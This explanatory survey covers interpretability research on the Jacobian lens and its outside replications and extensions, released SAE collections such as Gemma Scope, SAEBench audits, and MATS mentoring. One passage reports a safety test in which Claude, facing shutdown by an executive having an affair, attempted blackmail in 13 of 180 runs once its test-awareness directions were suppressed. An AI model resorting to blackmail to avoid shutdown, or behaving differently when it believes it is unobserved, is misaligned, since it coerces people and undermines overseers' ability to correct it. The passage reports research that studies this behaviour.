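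A matrix that records how every output responds to every input is called a Jacobian. For each layer ℓ, the team averaged the Jacobians and then used the result as a lens:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

The average covers a thousand 128-token passages, every position t in each passage, and the responses at that position and all later ones (t′). Because it includes later positions, the lens can find words the model is ready to output at some point, even if they won't come next. Averaging over many passages is meant to separate this general readiness from how the model is using a word in one particular text.

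Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on a question whose answer is "red". To answer it, the model must first work out that the planet is Mars. The researchers gave each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth.

| Lens | What happens to the activation first | What it shows on the Mars question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until about 58%, then Mars, then red |
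| Tuned lens | A correction trained to match the final prediction | Red from 38% onwards, with Mars only at lower ranks |
| J-lens | The average Jacobian | Color, then Mars, then red |

On six sets of prompts with a known hidden step, the J-lens found that step more reliably than the other two methods did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets, and Gurnee and colleagues still called the logit lens very useful. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. They regarded this as a strength because they wanted to find the hidden steps, not the answer, but it matters for judging one of the outside replications.

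### What Anthropic found with it

Finding a word in an activation doesn't prove the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers measured how strongly an activation pointed along the J-lens directions for two words, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Before it answers, the word "spider" appears in the Jacobian lens, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

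The team also swapped the answers directly, to test whether swapping "spider" worked only because its direction contains some of the direction for "8". Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percentage points of depth. This fits a model that first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing France with China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But only 76 of 192 such swaps, across sixteen types of question, worked. Doubling the strength raised that to 101. Swaps of number words worked least often.

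Other behaviour didn't depend on the J-lens directions. Asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, Claude named García Márquez. Swapping the Spanish direction for the French one changed its answer to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few J-lens directions can account for. J-space never explained more than 10% of the variation in activations. But in the heaviest version of the test, removing its ten strongest directions at each token brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Performance on multiple-choice and sentiment tests was almost unaffected. The team compared these findings to global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. They took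 no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

They also tried the lens on a safety test in which Claude learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test in 71% of runs. Removing the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" cut that to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

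Gurnee and colleagues credited the logit lens with the premise and the tuned lens with the idea of a separate linear map for each layer. They credited the averaging of Jacobians to an academic team led by Evan Hernandez, which had used it to predict facts such as which instrument a musician plays. They also cited earlier researchers who had used the logit lens to find the hidden step in two-step questions and had redirected the answer by changing that step. Anthropic added a better combination of these parts and many more experiments on what the directions do.

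### A review from a rival lab

Anthropic arranged for criticism in advance. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a piece by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. It also includes a review by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which Anthropic describes as containing an independent replication. Nanda is independent of Anthropic, but he works for another frontier lab. Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, who did the replication with him, were his MATS scholars.

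In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) called the work "fantastic". He was convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the J-lens accesses it better than the logit lens does. He was only partly persuaded that the lens would be useful in safety audits, and he offered no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain.

Because Anthropic shared a draft, the three could test the lens on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, in time for the review. They fitted it on 25 passages instead of a thousand.

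| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word the model is about to report | Weak positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a word in mind | Moderate success |
| Grouping of layers into bands | Similar, but less clean |
| Hidden English words in other languages, and misspelt words | Replicated |
| Concepts that a passage suggests but never names | Low scores, which Nanda still counted as a success |
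| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the hidden step had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhyming couplets and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda concluded that they had replicated the core claims, which seems generous for the causal ones. The two-step questions are Anthropic's best evidence that Claude reasons through J-space directions, and the Qwen result can't rule out the objection about spider and 8. Nanda suspected that the questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are related anyway, and he thought the failures on rhymes and arithmetic might be due to mistakes or a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but the group had not yet tested them.

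He also doubted the blackmail result. Steering a model away from words like "fake" may only stop it from writing them, and a model that hasn't written that it is being tested will probably continue differently. Anthropic's figures don't show whether the steering had this effect or changed what the model had recognised.

The replication also produced a new finding. A lens can show only single tokens, but Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each contain a whole phrase. On ambiguous sentences, the group often saw tokens meaning "what does it mean", which they called "interpretative meta-tokens". When they steered the model away from these tokens, it tended to miss jokes. For instance, it answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with a list of nutritional benefits instead of recognising the pun. Nanda presented the finding as preliminary because the group had chosen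 the prompts by hand and removing the tokens' directions without steering had little effect.

### The open models

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary dated July 6, announced the Jacobian lens paper, along with code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, an outside website for exploring models' internals. Within the week, Neuronpedia added ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen families. It offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and asked others to contribute more.

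The method is simple enough that some people reimplemented it without waiting for the code, or without knowing about it. Someone wrote *JLence* from the description alone, in a few hundred lines, and ran it on a Mac with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters. Another replication, *jspace-lenses*, supplies lenses for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Its maker fitted the lenses using random projections to reduce the computation. *J-Space*, an explainer, works through a small example on an open model for readers who want to try the lens themselves.

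Fitting a Jacobian lens takes little time and compute compared with training an SAE or an activation verbaliser. Gurnee and colleagues had found that a lens fitted on ten passages already beat the older lenses on Sonnet 4.5. Nanda's group fitted one to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four passages and eight H200 chips. A coding agent given the paper could do most of the implementation, though Nanda advised checking its work.

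One user tested whether a released lens could detect when a model followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746, and a program that only compared word frequencies scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the user had set beforehand. This supports Nanda's view that the lens is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

### The replication that failed

A self-described beginner, working on an old Mac with AI help, got the worst results with the J-lens. This person compared it with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of the 23 tested in the medium one.

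The small sample is unlikely to explain the failure. The first fit used only 30 passages, but a second fit on 150 gave nearly the same result, and Anthropic had needed far fewer than 150 on Claude. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix also reproduced the logit lens exactly, as it should if the code is correct.

A better explanation is the choice of test. The main comparison measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens was worst at this, so the result was consistent with Anthropic's. The experiment didn't test whether the lenses could find hidden steps such as Mars, which is the J-lens's purpose. GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens was first shown to work, and the logit lens's assumption about shared directions causes comparatively little error there.

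A second comparison, which is harder to dismiss, tested which lens better predicted the tokens one to five places further on. The J-lens ought to have an advantage there, but it did worse again. In GPT-2 medium, the reported gap grew with distance, from about 5 to 7 nats (a unit of log-probability), while in GPT-2 small it was 8 to 9 nats at every distance. These figures support a narrower conclusion than the tester's, which was that the problem grew with model size.

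A model's small size may not be the whole problem. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, tested a model with 0.8 billion parameters on hidden steps and found that the J-lens outperformed the logit lens, mostly in the middle layers. On rhymes, however, the two lenses scored 0.039 and 0.031 out of 1, so neither revealed much.

The GPT-2 test did give a useful warning that a lens can win by predicting common tokens whatever the text says. After the tester deleted all but the largest 1% of the numbers in the lens, it began winning at 7 of 11 layers. It did so by predicting commas, spaces and other common tokens, with only nine different top answers across 60 prompts.

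### Experiments by an AI agent

In *J-space, open models*, Elie Bakouch extended Anthropic's method with six experiments on open models. Bakouch says everything on the page except a personal note was "vibe coded". After reading Anthropic's paper, Bakouch had some ideas, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to suggest more, and let it run the experiments almost by itself on a computing cluster. Bakouch isn't a specialist in this area and says the work would not have happened without the model.

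If the middle layers act as a workspace that holds information, a nudge there should affect the output for longer than a nudge anywhere else. Fable tested this on six models. At most a quarter of a nudge's immediate effect carried over to the next token. After that, the effect of nudging one middle layer seemed to level off, barely fading between 12 and 96 tokens after the nudge.

The levelling off was mostly an artefact of the short passages. In a passage of 128 tokens, only nudges near the start can have an effect 96 tokens later, so the long-distance figures came from an unusual set of positions. In a Qwen model, the effect at 96 tokens was 56% of its strength at 12 tokens with these passages, but 26% with passages of 4,096 tokens, where it kept declining. Nudges in the early layers lasted longest, followed by those in the workspace layers, and those near the output faded fastest.

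This is evidence against a literal reading of "holding in mind", but weaker evidence against Anthropic's account. Gurnee and colleagues had already pointed out that a transformer can use attention to look up anything from earlier in the text, so its workspace doesn't need to keep information active the way a person's working memory does. The re-measurement is a good sign for agent-run research because it corrected an appealing result, but nobody outside the project seems to have repeated the re-measurement yet.

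### The R-lens

The J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contain nothing for the lens to find or whether the lens misses what is there. In August 2026, the R-lens provided evidence that the noise comes at least partly from the J-lens itself.

To compute a Jacobian, software works backwards from the final layer, combining the slopes of all the components on the way. A slope is how much a component's output changes when its input changes slightly. Errors build up with distance, so the earliest layers get the worst estimates. The R-lens leaves the model's ordinary computation alone and changes three of the slopes:

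- **Normalisation.** This step divides an activation by its overall size, so doubling the activation changes nothing. Added up over the whole activation, the ordinary slopes therefore give it no credit for the output. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant, which restores the credit.
- **The activation function.** Many models use a function called SiLU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. For an input of 2 the factor is 0.88 and the output 1.76. The ordinary slope at that point is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is too much. The R-lens uses 0.88 as the slope and gets exactly 1.76.
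- **Gates.** Some components multiply two numbers together. If they are 3 and 2, ordinary slopes credit each of them with the full product of 6, or 12 in all. The R-lens gives each of them 3.

These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an academic technique for tracing a network's output back to its causes. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, working at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and other Berlin institutions, extended it to the attention layers of transformers in *AttnLRP* (2024). In 2025, other researchers adapted the technique as relevance patching (RelP), a fast way to estimate which parts of a model matter for an answer. The R-lens takes its rules from RelP and leaves attention as it is.

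The R-lens group compared the two lenses on questions like Anthropic's, counting how often the hidden step appeared among the top ten words. The R-lens did better on every model except the smallest ordinary model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it.

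The group also removed each lens's direction for the hidden step and measured how many more questions the model got wrong. Across all layers, removing the R-lens direction caused the largest increase in errors on nearly every model. In the first half of the layers, this was not true for the two smaller mixture-of-experts models.

The larger gains on larger models are suggestive, but the group tuned the method on DeepSeek, the model with the biggest gain. According to the notes on the released lenses, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the DeepSeek version is the best of several variants the group tried and has extra rules for the model's experts. Part of DeepSeek's gain could come from choosing the best variant.

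Being able to read "Japan" at "sushi" in the early layers may show only that the two words are closely associated. The model isn't necessarily reasoning with a word just because it is readable. The damage from removing the directions is better evidence that the model uses them. If the goal is only to detect a concept, the R-lens often adds little, because most concepts also appear in later layers, where the J-lens can find them.

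### Who made the R-lens?

Blank, one of Nanda's two scholars at MATS, was very likely involved in the released lenses. The account that published them is called camilablank, and they were made with the same method as the Qwen replication, which uses 25 passages from the same collection, skips the first four tokens and measures responses at the second-to-last layer. The account name doesn't establish who else worked on them.

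If so, the R-lens came from people outside Anthropic but close to the labs. A MATS scholar counts as independent in the wide sense, but this one had a mentor at Google DeepMind and had seen Anthropic's paper before it was public. That early access probably helped the group publish an improvement within about a month.

The same release includes a template lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, which can show phrases such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand". Anthropic had said that a main weakness of the J-lens was its restriction to single tokens and had suggested ways around it, so here the outsiders were working on a problem the lab had already identified.

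Others applied the lens to problems of their own. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers 24 checkpoints of a fully open model, but it uses complete Jacobians only for the final version and 32 sample directions for the rest. Gurnee and colleagues had said they didn't know when the J-space emerges during training, and public checkpoints let outsiders study this without a lab's help.

### Anthropic takes the repair back

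In October 2026, Anthropic published a short note on the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*, its series of preliminary results. Kola Ayonrinde led the work in the Anthropic Fellows programme, with Jack Lindsey, one of the two people who conceived the original J-lens.

The J-lens gives every position in the text equal weight, but some positions contribute mostly noise. To build the J++ lens, the researchers sort a layer's activations into clusters, compute an average Jacobian for each, and combine them with learned weights:

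J++ = w₁·J₁ + w₂·J₂ + … + wₙ·Jₙ

In practice the weights mainly discard clusters that give poor readings. If one of three clusters produces only noise, its weight can fall to nearly zero, and the other two determine the lens. The researchers compute the Jacobians with the R-lens's altered slopes and filter out meaningless tokens at the end. The result is still a single matrix per layer, so anyone using a J-lens can switch to the new lens without changing anything else.

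In the project's own tests, the J++ lens found hidden steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. In their note, the researchers credit the R-lens as the source of the altered slopes and link to it, which is unusually clear evidence of a lab taking up outside work. They also released their code and lenses, which made the new method available to outsiders.

### Who led at each step?

| Date | Step | Who took it | Role | Who built on it |
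|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Logit lens | A volunteer | Originating | Outsiders and Anthropic |
| 2023 | Tuned lens | Belrose and colleagues, outside the labs | Extending | Anthropic, for one idea |
| July 2026 | J-lens and workspace experiments | Anthropic | Extending the lens and originating many of the findings | Everyone below |
| July 2026 | Qwen replication | A Google DeepMind researcher and two MATS scholars | Replicating, with one new finding | Probably the R-lens group |
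| From July 2026 | Lenses for open models | An outside platform and volunteers | Building tools | Outside testers |
| 2026 | GPT-2 test | A volunteer | Criticising | No documented uptake |
| 2026 | Tests of how long a nudge lasts | Bakouch, using Claude | Extending | No documented uptake |
| August 2026 | R-lens | Very probably a MATS scholar, with others | Extending | Anthropic's fellowship project |
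| October 2026 | J++ lens | An Anthropic fellow and an Anthropic researcher | Extending | Too recent to say |

The logit lens is one of the best examples of someone independent in the narrow sense leading the frontier labs, since six years later a frontier lab still described its own method as a refinement of it. Applying the unembedding to earlier layers takes only a few lines of code, so somebody else would probably have tried it before long, but they might not have explained it so openly or so early.

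Anthropic clearly led in the summer of 2026. Outsiders had used the logit lens for years, but nearly everything they did with the Jacobian lens started from Anthropic's experiments and list of open questions. Even the R-lens was an answer to one of those questions.

The R-lens group led only on the change to the slopes, and Anthropic might have found that without them. In the appendix to its July paper, Anthropic had already tested a lens with part of the backward pass frozen, in the attention layers, and reported that this could strengthen the lens's causal effect. Freezing other parts was a natural next step, and relevance propagation was a published technique. The outsiders were ahead by a couple of months at most, and they saved Anthropic's fellow the work of finding out which parts to freeze.

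## Do released tools such as Gemma Scope steer outside research?

Released tools steer outsiders towards particular models, and even particular layers. When a lab publishes trained SAEs for one model, that model becomes much easier to study than most others. Releases have less influence on what outsiders conclude, and outsiders have used the labs' SAEs to test the labs' methods. The labs also distribute many of their tools through software that outsiders built.

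### What Google DeepMind gave away

In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, its open-weights model family at the time. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs for every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs for the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer and the residual stream. These come in two sizes, which makes 408 SAEs, and versions with different levels of sparsity bring the total to more than 2,000. For the 27-billion-parameter model, only three of the 46 layers have SAEs.

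Few outsiders could have paid for Gemma Scope. It used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, or roughly 40,000 hours on one H100 chip at typical efficiency. Training an Activation Oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on the same chip. DeepMind also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is a little over a thousand terabytes). For the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer took up about 100 tebibytes. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days still typically cost at most a tenth as much as computing them again once.

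The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone use or alter the SAEs, even commercially, if they give credit. Lieberum and colleagues explained that the cost of training SAEs had limited research outside industry. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained large SAEs, but on closed models, so others could not easily build on their work. In its launch post, *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind also said it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research", a goal that served the company's interests too.

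The second collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025. It covers every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and chat versions. Each layer has 12 SAEs and 8 transcoders, for a total of roughly 7,500. The team also trained cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest sizes, and crosscoders, which are used to find features shared by several layers, for all five. These were harder to train because doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The licence is the same as before.

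DeepMind was partly following its users in the second release. McDougall and colleagues presented it as a response to a surge of work on circuits and said that others' research with the first collection had encouraged them. They also used a training step that Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and colleagues had introduced and Adam Karvonen had refined. This step briefly trains an SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

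### Releases from other companies and universities

In May 2025, Anthropic released its circuit-tracing method as a library that draws attribution graphs for open-weights models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as Anthropic Fellows, with two Anthropic researchers as mentors, and Decode Research built an interactive version on Neuronpedia. Users also need transcoders for the model they study, which are the most expensive part. The library does not include them, and the ones for Gemma came from Gemma Scope.

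OpenAI's SAEs gave outsiders less to work with. Its largest was for GPT-4, whose internals outsiders cannot access, and the ones it released in 2024 were for GPT-2 small. Outsiders made more use of a method OpenAI published in 2023, in which a language model describes what a neuron responds to. It was Neuronpedia's main way of labelling features until June 2025, when the site's founder, Johnny Lin, described a replacement in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025). The old method had given the label "citation numbers" to a feature that was active just before the number 8. The new method, which also uses the tokens that come next, labelled it "say 8".

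Universities can produce collections too. In October 2024, less than three months after Gemma Scope, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B. The team, from Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutions, used OpenAI's TopK design with several changes and trained on public text, whereas DeepMind's training text was private. They wanted to spare others from training the same SAEs again and hoped a shared collection would give researchers a common language.

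Alibaba's Qwen Team intended the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) to help developers build models, not only to help researchers understand them. In one case, the team reduced unwanted switches between languages by discouraging certain language features during fine-tuning. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced another set of SAEs, for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, and described Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope as extending what Gemma Scope had started.

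| Collection | Who made it | Models | SAEs and transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and parts of 27B | More than 400, or more than 2,000 with every sparsity level |
| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Fudan University and Shanghai institutes | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Google DeepMind | Ten Gemma 3 models, 270M to 27B | Roughly 7,500, plus multi-layer models |
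| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 544 |

### How a release changes what people study

A release such as Gemma Scope helps projects that span many layers far more than projects that study one. Outsiders can already train many SAEs on a single layer. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 on one layer each of two small models, using up to 500 million tokens. Following a concept through all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B requires an SAE at every layer, and DeepMind trained each of its own on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Gemma Scope provides these SAEs, which makes such a project possible on a student's budget.

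Gemma Scope doesn't help a student study how features form during training, because Google has not published Gemma 2's training checkpoints. It also helps little with inventing a new kind of SAE, which the student would still have to train. Steering vectors made from pairs of prompts already took little compute before Gemma Scope.

Released tools also affect which models researchers choose to study. DeepMind's first collection included just one set of transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B, which Lieberum and colleagues described in an appendix. Replacing an MLP layer with its transcoder harmed the model's predictions more than passing the layer's output through an SAE did, whereas Dunefsky's team had found the reverse on GPT-2 small. Yet when Anthropic's library came out ten months later, those transcoders made Gemma 2 2B the obvious place to start. In June 2025 it was the only model for which Neuronpedia's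 visitors could generate graphs on demand. In August, Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that the site was adding Qwen3 4B, thanks to transcoders from Anthropic's fellows.

Gemma Scope may even influence which layer outside researchers study. For Gemma 2 2B, DeepMind released SAEs in seven sizes for layer 12, but only two for most other layers. Karvonen and Rager's team also trained its Gemma SAEs at layer 12, as did Chanin (2026) for a later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* This isn't conclusive, because layer 12 is near the middle of the model, so the teams might have picked it anyway.

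A shared SAE also makes results easier to compare. Two groups that train their own SAEs may disagree about a finding because the SAEs were trained differently. Using the same Gemma Scope SAE rules out that explanation, so they can look for the cause in their experiments.

Google generally recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 features and medium sparsity. These suit most tasks, but the recommendation also means that many users will look at the same features. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, will switch its exercises from the first collection to the second. People who learn the methods on Gemma are likely to do their first projects on it too.

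### What the evidence of use can prove

About two weeks after Anthropic released the library, Lin reported that users had generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs. Neuronpedia as a whole had also received a record 100,000 automated requests in a day. People were clearly trying the tools, but a single script can send thousands of requests, and someone may generate a graph to start a study or just out of curiosity. Download counts would be even weaker evidence of research use, and Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page doesn't track them.

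Papers are better evidence, but it is hard to tell whether a tool led researchers to a question or just helped them answer it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, introduces Gemma Scope 2 as background. Both Gemma Scope papers end with lists of open problems that include what fine-tuning does to a model's internals. Those lists may have led outside researchers to the question, but DeepMind's researchers cited earlier work on it, so others were already interested.

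The two lists also show that outside research influences the team. The first list has 25 problems, including three on improving SAEs. The second has 22 and drops that category because the team had become less excited about new SAE designs. It adds emergent misalignment, which outsiders had discovered ten months before the release.

The strongest evidence of steering comes from circuit tracing, because the steering was deliberate. In August 2025, Lin wrote that Anthropic's researchers had spent significant time helping other organisations use the method, and described the aim as "onboarding others to a promising research direction". The effort worked, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode Research and two outside groups, Goodfire and EleutherAI, published a joint report. Four teams split the work of training and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder, which would have been slow for one team.

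Outsiders contributed work of their own, but all of it extended a method that Anthropic had chosen to promote. EleutherAI wrote a library for training cross-layer transcoders on modest hardware. Goodfire's researchers uploaded a graph for GPT-2 small. According to Neuronpedia, by 2026 Anthropic's library also supported transcoders trained by researchers at Meta, and one outside project was analysing patterns that recur across attribution graphs.

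### The equipment outsiders built

Much of the field's everyday software came from outside the labs. Neel Nanda started TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic and before joining Google DeepMind. The library lets researchers read or change a model's activations with a few lines of code. Joseph Bloom, who helped develop it, also started SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs. David Chanin now works on SAELens. Lin launched Neuronpedia in 2023. The site gives each feature a page with a label and examples of text that activates it. Neuronpedia now belongs to Decode Research, where Bloom and Curt Tigges have also worked.

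Charitable grants and volunteers have supported these three projects. The site doesn't charge researchers for higher limits on automated requests. In June 2025, Lin thanked three outside contributors for recent code. The US National Science Foundation funds NNsight through a grant to NDIF.

The Pythia models are also research tools built outside the frontier labs. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that began as a volunteer group, trained them with computing power from the company Stability AI and released them in 2023. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each comes with 154 checkpoints saved during training, so researchers can use them to study the questions about training that Gemma Scope can't help with.

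The labs use this equipment as well:

- Google DeepMind tested its Gated SAE on a Pythia model in 2024, among others.
- Lieberum and colleagues included TransformerLens code so that people could load Gemma 2 2B in the right form for the transcoders.
- Google's landing page for Gemma Scope 2 carries a SAELens label, which tells users which library to open the SAEs with.
- Neuronpedia hosts the demonstrations for both Gemma Scope collections, including Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), as well as pages for Anthropic's circuit tracer, Natural Language Autoencoders and Assistant Axis.

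Apart from the Pythia models, these examples mostly show labs using outsiders' software to distribute their work to outside users rather than to make their own discoveries. DeepMind trained Gemma Scope with its own code and wrote a separate tool, Mishax, to connect that code to the newest Gemma models. If Neuronpedia disappeared, DeepMind could still train SAEs, but outsiders would lose the easiest way to find out what the features in those SAEs respond to, so the labs' releases would influence them less.

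### Testing the labs' designs with SAEBench

By late 2024, researchers had proposed many improvements to SAEs, and most judged a new design by a single trade-off between how accurately it reconstructed activations and how many active features it used. *SAEBench*, from March 2025, tested whether that trade-off measured anything useful. Its two leaders, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, listed their affiliation as independent. They did the project at MATS with a grant from Open Philanthropy, and the cloud company Lambda donated computing time to Karvonen.

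The benchmark has eight measures, some of them quite different from reconstruction. One measures absorption, a fault that Chanin and colleagues identified in 2024. A feature might respond to 95% of the words that start with S but not to the rest, because more specific features respond to those instead. Anyone who relied on the feature to find words that start with S would miss the rest.

Another measure tests whether an SAE keeps separate ideas apart. The researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it partly learns to recognise gender. They then delete the few features most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on a balanced group:

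score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

If the classifier starts at 60%, reaches 75% after the deletion, and could have reached 90% with balanced training, the score is 15/30, or 0.5. The score is lower for an SAE that mixes gender with profession, because deleting its gender features also removes information about profession.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs, including Anthropic's original, OpenAI's TopK, and Google DeepMind's Gated and JumpReLU. They also tested SAEs from Gemma Scope. Anthropic's original design did worse than the others on five of the eight measures. More importantly, good reconstruction did not reliably predict good performance on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs, but they did best on five measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger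 SAEs were usually worse at separating concepts, except for Matryoshka SAEs, which generally improved with size.

The advantage on the gender test did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that the model represented professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work.

After SAEBench became the standard test for SAEs, outside researchers tested its reliability. Chanin, one of its authors, ran each measure five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, so any variation had to come from the measure. The most reliable measure, a newer one that uses 113 datasets to check whether a few features can identify a concept, varied by about 0.2%. Another, targeted probe perturbation, varied by 23% at one setting.

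Chanin also saved copies of several SAEs during training. At some settings, the scores for targeted probe perturbation and the gender test fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one. Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using both tests. Only seven of the 34 scores examined reliably distinguished four similar Matryoshka SAEs, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction.

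This removes some of the support for the Matryoshka design, which had done well on both of the rejected tests. Its low rate of absorption still counts in its favour, though Chanin did not audit that measure. The audit is most damaging to claims about small improvements. When Chanin compared very different designs, the measures broadly agreed on which was better, but their rankings of similar designs were almost unrelated.

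DeepMind had used a version of Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2 five months before Chanin's audit, and cited reduced absorption as a benefit. The SAEBench results may have encouraged that choice, but members of DeepMind's team had helped produce them. Nanda supervised SAEBench with Samuel Marks of Anthropic, and McDougall and Conmy, who worked on Gemma Scope 2, co-wrote it.

### Do releases set the agenda or help outsiders challenge it?

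Releases set part of the agenda for outside research, but they more often determine which models and layers outsiders study than give them a new question. Outsiders had been working on SAEs since 2022, so Gemma Scope did not create their interest. It probably moved much of their work to Gemma 2, and it made possible projects across many layers that hardly any of them could have afforded otherwise. The main exception is circuit tracing, where Anthropic supplied the question, the method and much of the training.

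Releases also made it easier for outsiders, who had no reason to defend the labs' methods, to check them. Chanin could not have run the same test on the SAEs for Claude or GPT-4. The labs must have expected some of this, since DeepMind, in both of its lists, invited researchers to look for flaws in SAEs.

But most of this checking assumed that researchers would use SAEs. SAEBench and Chanin's audit of it help researchers choose between kinds of SAE. Neither was designed to test whether researchers should use SAEs at all, although Karvonen and colleagues did report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks. A free collection of trained SAEs makes it easy for researchers to keep working on SAEs, even if they are critical of them. Outsiders who want to pursue a different method usually have to do the initial work themselves.

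## How independent are researchers whom the labs mentor, fund and hire?

Many researchers whom the labs mentor, fund or hire are less independent than their affiliations suggest. When a fellow takes on a project that an Anthropic researcher proposed, a frontier lab is directing the research, even though the fellow is not an employee. But the labs also hire people who became known for work they did elsewhere, so outside researchers can influence the labs as well.

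### How MATS fellows get their projects

MATS, the fellowship behind SAEBench and Activation Oracles, runs for ten to twelve weeks. In its call for summer 2026 fellows, MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years. The mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits, start-ups and government institutes. Competition for places has grown. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 63 of 429 applicants got in that winter. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places.

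Mentors usually propose the projects. The programme's Anthropic stream starts with a session in which researchers pitch projects they want done. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, whom MATS describes as the main decision-maker on key milestones. Fellows may also pitch their own ideas. Other mentors' approaches vary. A cybersecurity company's stream, for example, assigns the direction and leaves fellows "significant tactical freedom".

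Interpretability has depended heavily on a few mentors. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has worked with about 60 MATS scholars. In winter 2023–24, 30 people spent a month learning the field remotely from his curriculum and finished with a research sprint, after which he kept 10 for the main programme.

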